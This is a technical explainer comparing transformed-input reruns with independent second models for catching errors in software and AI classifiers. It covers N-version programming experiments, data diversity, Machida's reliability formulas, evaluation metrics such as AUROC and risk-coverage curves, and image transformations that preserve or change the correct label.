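# Transformed inputs as a substitute for independent models in catching AI errors

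## Background: two ways to get a second opinion from software

Redundant checking helps find errors in the output of a computer program or an AI model when the correct answer isn't available. The system produces two answers in different ways and treats a disagreement as a warning. The second answer can come from an *independent model*, a separately built program or model for the same task, such as an image classifier that another team trained. Despite the name, its errors may not be statistically independent of the first model's. The second answer can also come from a *transformed rerun*, in which the same model runs again on an altered input whose correct answer stays the same or changes in a known way. For example, a photograph of a dog still shows a dog when flipped left to right, and a reworded question still has the same answer.

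Rerunning a model on a transformed input is usually cheaper than using a second model, which someone has to build and maintain. It is less clear whether the rerun catches as many errors. Software engineers working on aircraft and reactor controls faced the same choice before modern AI, and they had worked out most of the basic math by the end of the 1980s.

### Why an identical rerun finds no design fault

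Engineers have long protected hardware by duplicating it, since two copies of a circuit wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* attributes the success of redundant hardware to this independence of physical failures, but cautions that the same conclusion does not immediately follow for software. Software fails because of design mistakes, which every copy shares. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that a program that has failed once on a particular input will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault. A second run therefore returns the same wrong answer, and comparing the two results does not reveal the error. Engineers call this a *common-mode failure*, in which all the redundant parts fail at once for the same reason.

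Some failures are exceptions because they depend on conditions that are hard to observe, such as what other programs on the same computer are doing, and these may vanish on a second attempt. The computer scientist Jim Gray named such faults "Heisenbugs" in 1985, after he noticed that a commercial system sometimes succeeded on a resubmitted input because events had reached it in a different order. Rerunning a program can catch these timing-dependent faults, but a fault in its logic will produce the same error again. A trained image classifier also repeats its errors, because its fixed weights give the same picture the same label.

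Each possible input to a program can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension for each number the program reads. The program fails at some of these points. An identical rerun uses the same point, so it fails again. A different program has its own set of failing points, which may not include this one. An altered input is a different point, which may lie outside the original program's failing set. Whether a second program avoids the failure depends on how the two failing sets overlap, and whether an altered input does depends on how far it must be from the original input to leave the failing set.

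Generative models can also be checked by *resampling*, which means asking the same question again and comparing the answers. The answers can differ because a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Resampling needs neither a transformation nor another model. However, all the answers come from the same weights, so a mistake that is highly probable under those weights will recur in most of the answers.

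### Detecting an error and correcting it

Two answers that disagree show that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. That is enough for *detection*, where the system flags the case and hands it to a person or a backup. *Correction* also requires the system to deliver the right answer, which takes either a third answer and a vote or a test that recognises a bad answer. A chapter by Knight and Susan Brilliant in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987), a progress report to NASA, distinguishes two versions of a program with a backup, which give detection, from three or more versions with a majority vote, which give correction.

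If both runs return the same wrong answer, the detector flags nothing, and the result is a *missed error*. If the original answer is right and only the check is wrong, the detector raises a *false alarm*. Detecting an error requires less of the second opinion than correcting it does, because two answers that are wrong in different ways still raise the flag, even though a vote between them can't produce the right answer.

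*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) quantifies the difference. Let g be the probability that a randomly chosen program is fault-free. A pair that shuts the plant down at any disagreement is unsafe only if both programs are faulty, which has probability (1 − g)². A voting triple is certain to mask every fault only if at least two of its three programs are fault-free. The probability that fewer than two are fault-free is (1 − g)²(1 + 2g). The triple's risk is therefore 1 + 2g times the pair's, or nearly three times when g is close to 1. At g = 0.75, the pair is safe in 94% of cases and the triple in 84%. The pair's disadvantage is that it stops work whenever either program errs.

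### A different program: N-version programming

In the late 1970s, L. Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on every input, and a voter takes the majority result. The hope was that the teams would make different mistakes. If their failures were statistically independent, two programs that each fail once in a thousand inputs would fail together only once in a million.

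John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in the mid-1980s. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from a single specification for a missile-defence problem, the Launch Interceptor Program. Each program took a list of radar points, checked them against 15 geometric conditions and determined whether to launch. Every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests before it ran on a million random inputs, drawn to match what people at Boeing considered realistic use.

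Knight and Leveson used the 27 programs' individual failure rates to calculate the probability that two or more would fail on the same input if their failures were independent. They multiplied this probability by the one million inputs to get the expected number of joint failures, then compared it with the actual number. The programs rarely failed: six never did, the average failure rate was 0.0007, and the worst was 0.009. Two independent programs at the average rate would fail together about once in two million inputs. Joint failures were so much more common than expected that Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

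Knight and Leveson later insisted, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that their only conclusion was that the programs did not fail independently, though readers have often taken them to mean that a second program is useless. They gave an average failure rate of 0.00004 for systems of three voting versions, about a seventeenth of the rate for a single program. Three equally good and truly independent programs would have had a rate of roughly 0.0000015. Voting therefore improved reliability, but a calculation that assumed independence would have overstated the improvement more than twentyfold.

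Programs written by people who never spoke to each other can still fail on the same inputs. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee gave the standard explanation in 1985, which is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs contain a trap that catches half of all programmers, and that nobody fails on the rest. A typical program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs. Instead, both fail on a quarter of the trapped inputs, or 0.25% of all inputs, which is a hundred times more. Bishop adds that, under a later refinement of the theory, joint failures can be rarer than if they were independent, provided that different inputs are hard for the two development processes.

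The specification may have made matters worse in this case. Bishop points out that the Launch Interceptor Program combines many of its intermediate results with a logical OR, which hides a wrong value whenever another input to the OR is true. The hidden errors of two programs then tend to surface on the same inputs, those that make the other inputs to the OR false. Bishop suggests that the example could be close to a worst case in this respect. But the finding did not depend on that one problem, since a NASA experiment with 20 programs for an inertial guidance task also rejected independence. The averages that Knight and Leveson tabulate imply that voting reduced failures thirtyfold in the NASA experiment, while Bishop reports an unbiased estimate of only fourfold.

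One of the critics' objections matters more for detecting errors than it did in the original dispute. Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, complained that the experiment counted a system as failed whenever a majority of its versions failed, even if their wrong outputs differed. Knight and Leveson replied that a voter with no correct majority cannot deliver the service, so the system has failed. They are right if the goal is to correct errors. But a detector would have caught the cases where the wrong outputs differed, so a count of joint failures gives an upper limit on missed errors.

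Brilliant and Knight examined the individual faults and found that pairs with identical failure behaviour were very rare. Much more often, two faults produced the same wrong output on some inputs, while each also caused failures of its own on others. This helps in testing, because the inputs on which only one program fails will eventually expose its fault. In operation, though, comparing the programs misses an error each time their wrong outputs match.

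AI systems can now write the versions. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with the original specification and programs written by AI coding tools. Of 69 combinations of tool, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those programs never failed in a million cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Voting among three programs cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131.

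The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst triple failed 419 times. The Python programs also had 419 joint failures among themselves, as did the Rust programs and the Pascal programs. Voting seems to have removed isolated mistakes but left a shared one. The main mistake involved a condition in the specification that tests whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

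Resampling does worse than mixing models on the same kind of measurement. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write solutions to 224 programming problems, with five random samples for each language and style of prompt. They then formed voting groups and measured what fraction of the gain expected from independent failures each group achieved. Groups that mixed models achieved 0.44, while groups from a single model achieved 0.27 with three versions and 0.24 with five. Mixing prompting strategies made almost no difference, since groups of three achieved 0.41 with a shared strategy and 0.44 with mixed ones.

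These fractions measure how much the vote helps, not how good the result is. The single-model groups of five were more reliable in absolute terms, at 0.94 against 0.91. Nogueira and colleagues note that a set of strong but highly correlated programs can be very reliable while gaining little from redundancy.

### A different input: data diversity

In *Data Diversity* (1986), Paul Ammann and John Knight proposed keeping the program the same and changing its input. They observed that programs often fail only in special cases, and that many can take the same input in a large number of logically equivalent forms. It should therefore be possible to rewrite an input to avoid a special case without changing the question. They would make this change deliberately, whereas earlier systems had relied on circumstance for a similar effect. One earlier design gave two versions of a program sensor readings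 taken at slightly different moments, in the hope that the two would not fail at once.

They call the change *re-expression*. If a program uses only the relative positions of a set of points, rotating the coordinate system or shifting its origin preserves all the information it needs, so the program must give an equivalent answer. A looser kind of re-expression alters a sensor reading by less than the sensor's error. The new answer may then differ from the original, and it is as acceptable only if the application tolerates such errors.

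The result depends on the *failure region*, a connected part of the input space in which the program gives wrong outputs. Ammann and Knight mapped slices through two such regions in the Launch Interceptor programs by varying two coordinates and holding everything else fixed. At the resolution they used, neither region had correct outputs scattered inside it, but the regions differed greatly in size. On a scale where coordinates run from −40 to 40, one slice needed a grid with steps of 0.2 and the other a grid with steps of 0.000001. A tiny change that moves an input out of the small region would usually leave it inside the large one.

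The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) illustrate the coding agents' circle mistake. The smallest circle containing them has radius 5, but the faulty program uses the circle through all three, which has radius 13. It therefore wrongly answers no when asked whether the points fit inside a circle of radius 8. If each point moves by 0.1 in any direction, the radius of the circle through them stays above 10, so the answer is still wrong. The program is also wrong for a radius of 12.9, but that input is close to the edge of the failure region, so nearly half of all such moves will produce the correct answer.

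Ammann and Knight described two ways to use re-expression. A *retry block* runs the program and checks the output with an acceptance test. If the output fails, the system re-expresses the input and runs the program again, repeating this until an output passes or time runs out and a backup takes over. *N-copy programming* runs several copies of the program side by side on differently expressed inputs and votes on the results. The transformed rerun is N-copy programming with two copies and an alarm instead of a vote. If the input lies near a point where the correct output changes, the two copies may disagree even though both are right, a problem that does not arise with identical inputs.

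Their model of the retry block is short. Let p be the probability that the program fails on an ordinary input. Given such a failure, let q be the probability that a re-expressed version of that input fails as well. With n retries and a perfect acceptance test, the block fails only if the original run and all n retries fail. Since q differs from one failing input to another, one has to average over them:

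expected failure probability = p × mean of qⁿ

The mean of qⁿ is a multiplier on the original failure rate. A value of 1 means that the retries removed no failures, and 0 means that they removed all of them. With a single retry, the multiplier is the mean of q. This is the *repeat rate*, the probability of a wrong result on the second input given a wrong result on the first.

In their pilot study, which Knight's report to NASA reproduces in full, Ammann and Knight used seven known faults from the Launch Interceptor programs. They moved every radar point to a random place on a circle of radius 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 around its original position. The original experiment had rounded its radar points to the nearest 0.1, so even the largest move was no bigger than the rounding step. For each of a set of inputs known to trigger a fault, they estimated q from 50 random re-expressions, then calculated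 the multiplier for one, two and three retries.

Four of the seven faults vanished at every setting, with a multiplier of 0.00 even after one retry at the smallest displacement. The other three behaved quite differently:

| Fault | Displacement | 1 retry | 2 retries | 3 retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 6.2 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 6.2 | 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
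| 7.1 | 0.001 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 7.1 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 7.1 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 9.1 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 9.1 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 9.1 | 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Fault 6.2 kept 75% of its failure probability after three retries at the largest displacement. In the slices above, it has the large region, and fault 6.3, one of the four that disappeared, has the tiny one. For faults 7.1 and 9.1, the size of the displacement mattered more than the number of retries. Three retries at a displacement of 0.01 left fault 9.1 with 74% of its failures, while a single retry at 0.1 left it with 39%.

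The last line of the table shows the effect of repeated retries. One retry leaves 0.39 of the failures of fault 9.1. If each further retry had the same, independent chance of success, two would leave 0.39² = 0.15 and three 0.39³ = 0.06. The published figures are 0.19 and 0.07. Retries remove fewer failures than they would if they were independent because some cases are harder than others, which is the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave for separate programs.

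The mean of q² equals the square of the mean of q plus the variance of q, so it exceeds the square of the mean whenever q varies. The same inequality holds for higher powers. Suppose half of the failing inputs lie near the edge of the region, where a retry fails with probability q = 0.1, and half lie deep inside, where q = 0.9. The mean is 0.5, so independent retries would leave 25% of the failures after two retries. The true figure is 41%, the average of 0.01 and 0.81. Most of the inputs that fail the first retry lie deep inside the region, so they will probably fail the next one as well.

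The three-retry entries may be inaccurate. For any distribution of q, the mean of q³ must be at least (mean of q²)² / (mean of q). For fault 9.1 at 0.1, that minimum is about 0.09, but the published figure is 0.07. The three-retry figures for fault 7.1 are also below their minimums. This may be because Ammann and Knight approximated the averages from sampled data. A third retry probably helped a little less than the table suggests.

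A larger reservation is that the model depends on a perfect acceptance test, which detects every wrong output, and detecting wrong outputs is the problem to be solved. Without such a test, the system can only compare the two runs, so the one-retry column is the relevant one. For fault 6.2 at the largest displacement, the rerun would give a correct output, and so contradict the original, in 13% of failures. In the other 87%, both outputs would be wrong, and the comparison would raise an alarm only if they differed. The sample is also small. The seven faults come from a collection of 27 programs that averaged 1.6 faults each, and all involve one geometrical problem whose inputs tolerate small changes.

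*Data diversity* (Ammann and Knight, 1988), the journal version of the paper, extended the treatment to N-copy programming. Knight, Ammann and Santos (1991) studied detection separately in *The Effectiveness of Data Diversity As An Error Detection*. They planted faults in several pieces of commercial software and ran each program on sets of related inputs whose outputs should have been the same or related in a simple way. They counted any unexpected difference between the outputs as a detection, without using an acceptance test, and concluded that data diversity can be an effective way to detect errors. Planted faults are an imperfect substitute for natural ones, however. A fault that has survived a manufacturer's own testing may have a failure region of quite a different size and shape from one that a researcher inserts, and the pilot study had already shown that the results depend heavily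 on these properties.

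## Measuring whether a transformed rerun matches a second model

Choosing between a changed input and a changed program requires measuring both on the same scale. Fumio Machida, a computer scientist at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, proposed a way to do this for machine learning in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (2019). He reduced each check to one number that anyone with labelled test data can estimate.

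### Repeat rate and error overlap

Suppose that a model is wrong on a fraction f of inputs, and that the system fails only when both of its answers are wrong. With one model and two inputs, the number that matters is the repeat rate, which Machida calls β. This is the mean of q in Ammann and Knight's model of a single retry. The system's failure probability is

one model, two inputs: β × f

With two models and one input, the corresponding number is the *error overlap*, α. It is the number of inputs that both models get wrong, divided by the number that the more accurate model gets wrong. If f is now the error rate of the more accurate model, the failure probability is

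two models, one input: α × f

When the model under test is more accurate than the second model, both formulas contain the same f, so the transformed rerun does better whenever β is below α.

If the second model is more accurate than the first, a rerun can match it only if β is lower than α. Suppose the first model, the one under test, is wrong on 5% of inputs and the second on 2%. At α = 0.5, both are wrong on 1% of inputs, and a rerun can match that only if β is 0.2. In a later talk, Machida (2025) redefined α as the share of the first model's errors on which the second model is also wrong. The redefined α can be compared directly with β, whichever model is more accurate.

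A system can also change both things at once, by giving the original input to model 1 and the altered input to model 2. Suppose that model 1 has failed on the original. Machida finds the probability that model 2 fails as well by asking what model 1 would have done with the altered input:

- Model 1 would have failed again, with probability β. The altered input is then one of model 1's errors, and model 2 shares a fraction α of those. This case contributes αβ.
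- Model 1 would have been right, with probability 1 − β. Among the inputs that model 1 gets right, model 2 fails at a rate of (f₂ − αf₁)/(1 − f₁). This case contributes (1 − β)(f₂ − αf₁)/(1 − f₁).

Here f₁ and f₂ are the two error rates, and model 1 is at least as accurate as model 2. Adding the cases and multiplying by f₁ gives

two models, two inputs: f₁ × [αβ + (1 − β)(f₂ − αf₁)/(1 − f₁)]

Machida's numerical example sets both error rates to 0.2. With β = 0.4 and α = 0.5, the rerun fails with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and the second model with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. For two models on two inputs, the two cases contribute 0.20 and 0.075, so the failure probability is (0.20 + 0.075) × 0.2 = 0.055.

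The paper also gives a compact version of the third formula, f₁ × [(β − f₁)α + f₂], which yields 0.06 but does not seem to follow from the derivation. Collecting the terms gives f₁ × [α(β − f₁) + f₂(1 − β)]/(1 − f₁), which yields 0.055 as before. If β = 1, model 1 repeats every error, so changing the input achieves nothing and the result should be 0.10, the same as for two models on one input. The compact formula gives 0.12. The discrepancy does not change the ranking in this example.

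The figure of 0.055 is probably optimistic for another reason. The derivation assumes that, once we know how model 1 would do on the altered input, knowing that it failed on the original doesn't change our estimate of model 2's chance of failing. But a blurred photograph that model 1 got wrong is likely to be hard for model 2 too, even if model 1 gets it right after a small shift. Still, the University of Tsukuba's *Theoretical Model for Reliability Assessment of Machine Learning Systems*, a summary of Machida's later journal article, describes the combination as the most stable way to improve reliability under generally assumed conditions.

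### What 980 zeros can and cannot settle

*N-version Machine Learning System*, a web page from Machida's group, the Laboratory for System Dependability, illustrates the choice with 980 handwritten zeros from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. The group classified them with a random forest, a support vector machine and a convolutional neural network. All three models misclassified the same two zeros. The group then used the convolutional network alone, on noisy and slightly rotated copies, and it misclassified every version of only one zero.

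The transformed inputs' apparent advantage depends on three images. The full counts in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* (Machida, 2019) show that the convolutional network misread only three zeros, so the comparison is two out of three against one out of three. The 95% confidence intervals are 21% to 94% and 6% to 79%. Small changes in the set-up also change the result. Three neural networks of different designs all misread one zero, while the single network, with a shifted copy added to its inputs, read every zero correctly in at least one version.

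The same paper covers all 10,000 test digits, of which the convolutional network misread 109. Its published rates are enough to work out how many of those errors each second run shared, and how often the second run was wrong where the network had been right:

| Second run | Also wrong on the 109 errors | False alarms on 9,891 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, digit shifted two pixels | 70 (64%) | 323 |
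| Same network, digit rotated 20 degrees | 76 (70%) | 615 |
| Same network, noise added | 93 (85%) | 35 |
| Random forest | 82 (75%) | 211 |
| Support vector machine | 73 (67%) | 223 |
| Fully connected network | 56 (51%) | 99 |
| Deeper convolutional network | 46 (42%) | 43 |

Rerunning the model on a digit shifted by two pixels repeats fewer of its original errors than the random forest or the support vector machine does, but raises more false alarms than either. Both of the other neural networks repeat fewer errors than the shifted rerun and raise fewer false alarms. Whether the rerun matches a second model therefore depends on which second model is available.

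Even the best second model in the table is far from independent. The deeper network made 89 errors and the original network made 109, and they shared 46, compared with about one expected by chance.

Machida repeated the experiment on 2,520 photographs of Belgian traffic signs, of which the convolutional network misread 130. The rotated copies repeated 102 of these errors (β = 0.78), and the fully connected network shared 106 (α = 0.82), so the rule favours the rerun. However, the rotated copies raised 449 false alarms, compared with 141 for the fully connected network. The convolutional network misread three of the 45 stop signs. No shift, rotation or noise corrected any of these errors, and the altered copies together raised false alarms on 29 of the other 42 signs. The fully connected network read every stop sign correctly, so it exposed all three errors with no false alarms.

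An image can contain many object-detection errors, so Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, counted errors object by object in images from a driving simulator. A single detector was wrong on 19.4% of objects on average, counting both missed objects and detections of objects that weren't there. When they added a second camera view from 30 centimetres to the side, both runs were wrong on 15.5%. When they instead added a detector of a different design, both detectors were wrong on 9.6%. These figures imply a β of roughly 0.80 and an α of roughly 0.49. But when they paired the detector with another from its own YOLO family, both were wrong on 14.5% to 15.6%, hardly better than moving the camera.

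Nagao and Machida also report the share of objects that every version gets right. The two figures limit how well or badly any voting scheme can do, because voting can't recover an object that every version gets wrong and won't lose one that every version gets right.

### What a comparison catches

Machida's model counts every case where both answers are wrong, but comparing the two answers misses only the cases where the wrong answers match. The two counts are equal in yes-or-no tasks, which have only one wrong answer, but can differ widely when many answers are possible. The model also leaves out false alarms.

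An invented example shows how much these omissions can matter. A model answers 10,000 items and gets 500 wrong. The rerun and the second model are each wrong on 300 of those 500, so α and β are both 0.6 and the two checks tie in Machida's model. The rerun repeats the original wrong answer all 300 times, or on 60% of the errors. The second model repeats it only 150 times, or on 30% of the errors, and gives a different wrong answer the other 150 times. On the 9,500 items the first model got right, the rerun differs from the original answer 3% of the time and the second model differs 4% of the time.

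| | Transformed rerun | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 200 | 350 |
| Missed errors | 300 | 150 |
| False alarms | 285 | 380 |
| Share of alarms that are real errors | 41% | 48% |

The second model catches 150 more errors than the rerun but also raises 95 more false alarms, so comparing their catches directly is unfair. One way to correct for this is to follow up only three out of four of the second model's alarms, chosen at random. That reduces its false alarms to 285, the same as the rerun's, and its catches to about 262, compared with the rerun's 200. If the reviewers can handle only 285 false alarms, the second model's advantage is about 62 errors, not 150.

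### Scores that do not depend on one threshold

Many checks produce a graded warning score instead of a yes or no. The score can be the number of altered copies of the input that lead to a different answer from the original, or the drop in the model's confidence in its original answer. The user chooses a threshold above which the system raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms.

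*AUROC* summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every wrong answer scores higher than every correct one. The name stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of errors caught against the false-alarm rate.

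For a yes-or-no alarm, AUROC equals (1 + share of errors caught − false-alarm rate) / 2. In the invented example, that gives 0.685 for the rerun and 0.83 for the second model.

AUROC does not reflect how common errors are. If the model made only 5 errors in 10,000 items instead of 500, the rerun would still score 0.685, but it would catch two errors and raise about 300 false alarms. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, make the related criticism that AUROC ignores the accuracy of the underlying classifier. AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. A hospital that can review 1% of its correctly read scans does not need to know how a check performs when it flags half of them.

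Such a user should ask for the share of errors caught at a fixed false-alarm rate. The tester sets the threshold so that, for example, 1% of correct answers trigger an alarm, and then counts the errors above it. Some papers fix the true positive rate instead. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024), for example, includes the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate among its measures. Readers need to check which class a paper calls positive. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, treats errors as positive, but a paper that treats correct answers as positive will report quite a different number under the same name.

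A *risk-coverage curve* plots *selective risk*, the share of wrong answers among those users receive, against *coverage*, the share of items the system answers. Without any check, the invented model has a coverage of 100% and a risk of 5%. The rerun withholds 485 answers, reducing coverage to 95.2% and risk to 3.2%. The second model withholds 730, reducing coverage to 92.7% and risk to 1.6%. If the check produces a graded score, the tester can draw the curve by accepting the least suspicious answers first and plotting the risk as coverage grows.

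The accuracy of released answers and the share of answers withheld can each mislead without the other. Wakigami, Machida and Phung-Duc (2023), in *Reliability and Performance Evaluation of Two-input Machine Learning Systems*, ran one network on images of digits and on copies shifted by one pixel, and released an answer only when the two results agreed. Between 99.5% and 99.9% of the released answers were correct, compared with 96.8% for the network alone. But they did not report how often the results disagreed, so a reader can't tell whether the system withheld 3% of its answers or 20%.

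High coverage also does not mean that the accepted answers are correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared language models' repeated answers on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. For the most consistent frontier model, agreement among the answers was at least 0.8 on 77% of entries, and 48% of those were wrong.

Researchers often reduce the whole curve to the area under it (AURC). Traub and colleagues show that this gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. At low coverage the system has accepted only a few answers, so one confident mistake makes the risk very high. They propose averaging *generalized risk* instead, which divides the accepted errors by all items, including those withheld. In the invented example, generalized risk is 3% for the rerun and 1.5% for the second model. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six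 datasets, switching measures substantially changed the ranking on five of them.

### Rules for a fair test

The test needs labelled data from the task the system will be used for, because neither β nor the false-alarm rate carries over from one task to another. For example, Machida's two-pixel shift raised false alarms on 3% of correctly read digits but 21% of correctly read traffic signs.

The labels that mark answers as right or wrong have to be more accurate than the model being tested. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade answers, and it disagreed with a human grader on fewer than 6% of 100 samples. That is tolerable when the tested model is often wrong, but if only 5% of its answers are wrong, a grader with a 6% error rate could produce more false labels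 than there are real errors. Each correct answer that it marks as wrong will look like an error that both runs repeated, which makes every check seem worse than it is.

Both checks should have a *matched budget*, meaning the same number of model runs. The budgets in Machida's digit comparison were unequal. The original image and its three altered copies took four runs, and at least one altered copy gave the right answer for 66 of the 109 errors. Three different neural networks took three runs, and the two additional networks exposed 80 of the errors. The networks also raised fewer false alarms, 125 against 864 for the altered copies. The altered copies did worse despite having an extra run, so the unequal budget doesn't undermine the result. If they had done better, it would have been hard to tell whether the extra run was the reason.

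The number of runs only roughly measures compute, since models differ in size and some checks need less than a full run. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), the second model reads the first model's answer in a single pass, whereas checks that compare sampled answers typically generate three to five complete ones. More runs of one model also don't always make up for the lack of a second model. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that two large models flagged the errors of Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, better than 100 samples from Qwen2.5-7B itself did. Ali used resampling, though, and rewording the questions might have worked better.

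The two checks should also have the same false-alarm rate. If the checks give graded scores, the tester can set each threshold on one part of the labelled data and count the errors caught on another. Choosing the thresholds on the test items would give an unfair advantage to whichever check has more settings to adjust.

Another baseline is the model's own confidence, which requires no second run. A classifier assigns a probability to each label and a language model assigns one to each word, so a low probability can serve as a warning. If neither the rerun nor the second model catches errors better than this baseline, there is no reason to use either.

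*Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested ways to detect false answers from two small language models and found that simple scores were competitive with more elaborate ones. On Qwen2.5-3B, a score based on the model's own word probabilities had an AUROC of 0.887, and the best method that compared sampled answers had 0.892. On Llama-3.2-3B, a score based on how many words the samples had in common had an AUROC of 0.836, while two more elaborate comparisons had 0.723 and 0.691.

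Those rankings are less certain than their three decimal places suggest. Of the 200 questions, Llama answered 12 correctly and Qwen 5, so each AUROC depends on how a few correct answers compare with the rest. The confidence intervals were between 0.13 and 0.36 wide. A good model gets most answers right, and its small number of errors limits precision in the same way. The number of errors in the test set therefore limits what the test can show about β and α, however many items it contains.

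By the usual sample-size formula, a tester would need nearly 400 errors to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the β of 0.4 in Machida's example from the α of 0.5. That means about 8,000 labelled items for a model that is wrong 5% of the time, and 80,000 for one wrong 0.5% of the time.

Published comparisons often omit the uncertainty. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) names several studies that reported the overlap between two classifiers' errors without giving an interval, and recommends the *bootstrap*. The tester draws a new sample of the same size from the test items, with replacement, recalculates the result, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw should compare the rerun and the second model on the same items, because an error that is hard for one check is often hard for the other. *Performance uncertainty in medical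 image analysis* (2026) found this simple version of the bootstrap the most robust across the settings it examined.

The bootstrap has two weaknesses. It treats each item as separate evidence, but twenty questions about one contract, or twenty frames from one video, may all go wrong for the same reason. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026), a study of software that extracts clauses from contracts, avoids this by resampling whole contracts. The bootstrap also breaks down when every outcome is the same. If a check misses none of the errors in the test, no resample will contain a miss either, and the interval will have zero width. For such cases the study uses the Wilson interval, which allows for outcomes that could easily be absent from a small sample. None of the three misread zeros survived all the altered copies, and the Wilson interval for the share that would survive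 runs from 0% to 56%.

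## Transforming images and comparing the predictions

To check an image classifier's prediction, the user transforms the image in a way that keeps its correct label, such as flipping it left to right, and runs the classifier on both versions. If the two outputs differ by more than a threshold, the user flags a possible error. Setting the threshold requires some labelled images, but choosing the transformation is harder.

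### Which changes keep the right answer

The change has to be large enough to move the image out of the failure region. But a large change can damage the content, so the classifier may get the copy wrong after getting the original right. The kind of change also matters. In Machida's test on handwritten digits, fewer errors persisted after a small shift than after a rotation, and the shift also caused fewer false alarms.

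*Vision-language models*, which take an image and a question and answer in words, can change their answers even when the image is altered in ways people would barely notice. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) applied several meaning-preserving changes to the images in SEEDBench, a multiple-choice test, and recorded the answers of Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model. Adding text to the image changed the answer on about 24% of images, and at least one of the changes did so on about 38%. A check that raised an alarm whenever any of the answers changed would therefore flag more than a third of the images. Not all of these would be false alarms, because the 38% includes images the model originally got wrong.

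Some standard transformations change the correct answer. A horizontal flip turns the letter b into d and a sign for a left bend into one for a right bend. It also makes a tumour in the left lung appear in the right, and makes a normal chest X-ray look like one of a patient with dextrocardia, a rare condition in which the heart points to the right. Converting a picture to greyscale removes the answer to a question about the colour of a car.

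Whether a change to an image is valid for checking a vision-language model depends on the question. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) separated questions that depend on orientation, such as "Is the squirrel climbing up?", from questions that don't, and rotated the images through a full circle in 30-degree steps. Answers to the orientation-dependent questions changed much more often, as they should, but a considerable number of the other answers changed too. A rotation check that didn't separate the two kinds of question would count many appropriate changes as errors.

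An invalid transformation is still usable if it changes the correct answer in a predictable way. The model should label the mirrored left-bend sign as a right-bend sign, so the user can swap the two labels before comparing. Someone has to list all such pairs in advance, and a forgotten pair will cause false alarms.

Image-editing models have made more transformations possible, such as changing the weather or the colour of a car, but nobody can guarantee that an edit changes nothing else. Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, used such edits to test driving and rover software before deployment. They warn that an edit that turns a stopped school bus into a sedan makes a rule against passing the bus irrelevant. In their tests, an average of 93.4% of the edited images kept the content that the relevant rule depended on. The lowest figure was 71.4%, for edits to the density of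 trees, though visual inspection suggested that the automatic check behind these figures was too strict.

An average of 93.4% may be enough for finding faults in a laboratory, but it would be low for a check in daily use. In the earlier invented example, the model got 9,500 items right. If 6.6% of the edits to those items changed the correct answer, and the model changed its answer to match, the check would raise 627 false alarms, more than the model's 500 errors.

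### Comparing class probabilities

The simplest comparison looks only at whether the label changed. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, use the probabilities of all the classes instead. Their basic method has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the image. It produces a score, or *logit*, for each class, and a standard formula called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1.
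2. Run the classifier on the flipped copy to get a second set of probabilities.
3. Calculate the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the two sets. If p is a class's probability for the original and q its probability for the copy, the divergence is the sum over all classes of p × ln(p/q). It is zero when the two sets are identical.
4. Reject the classification if the divergence is above the threshold.

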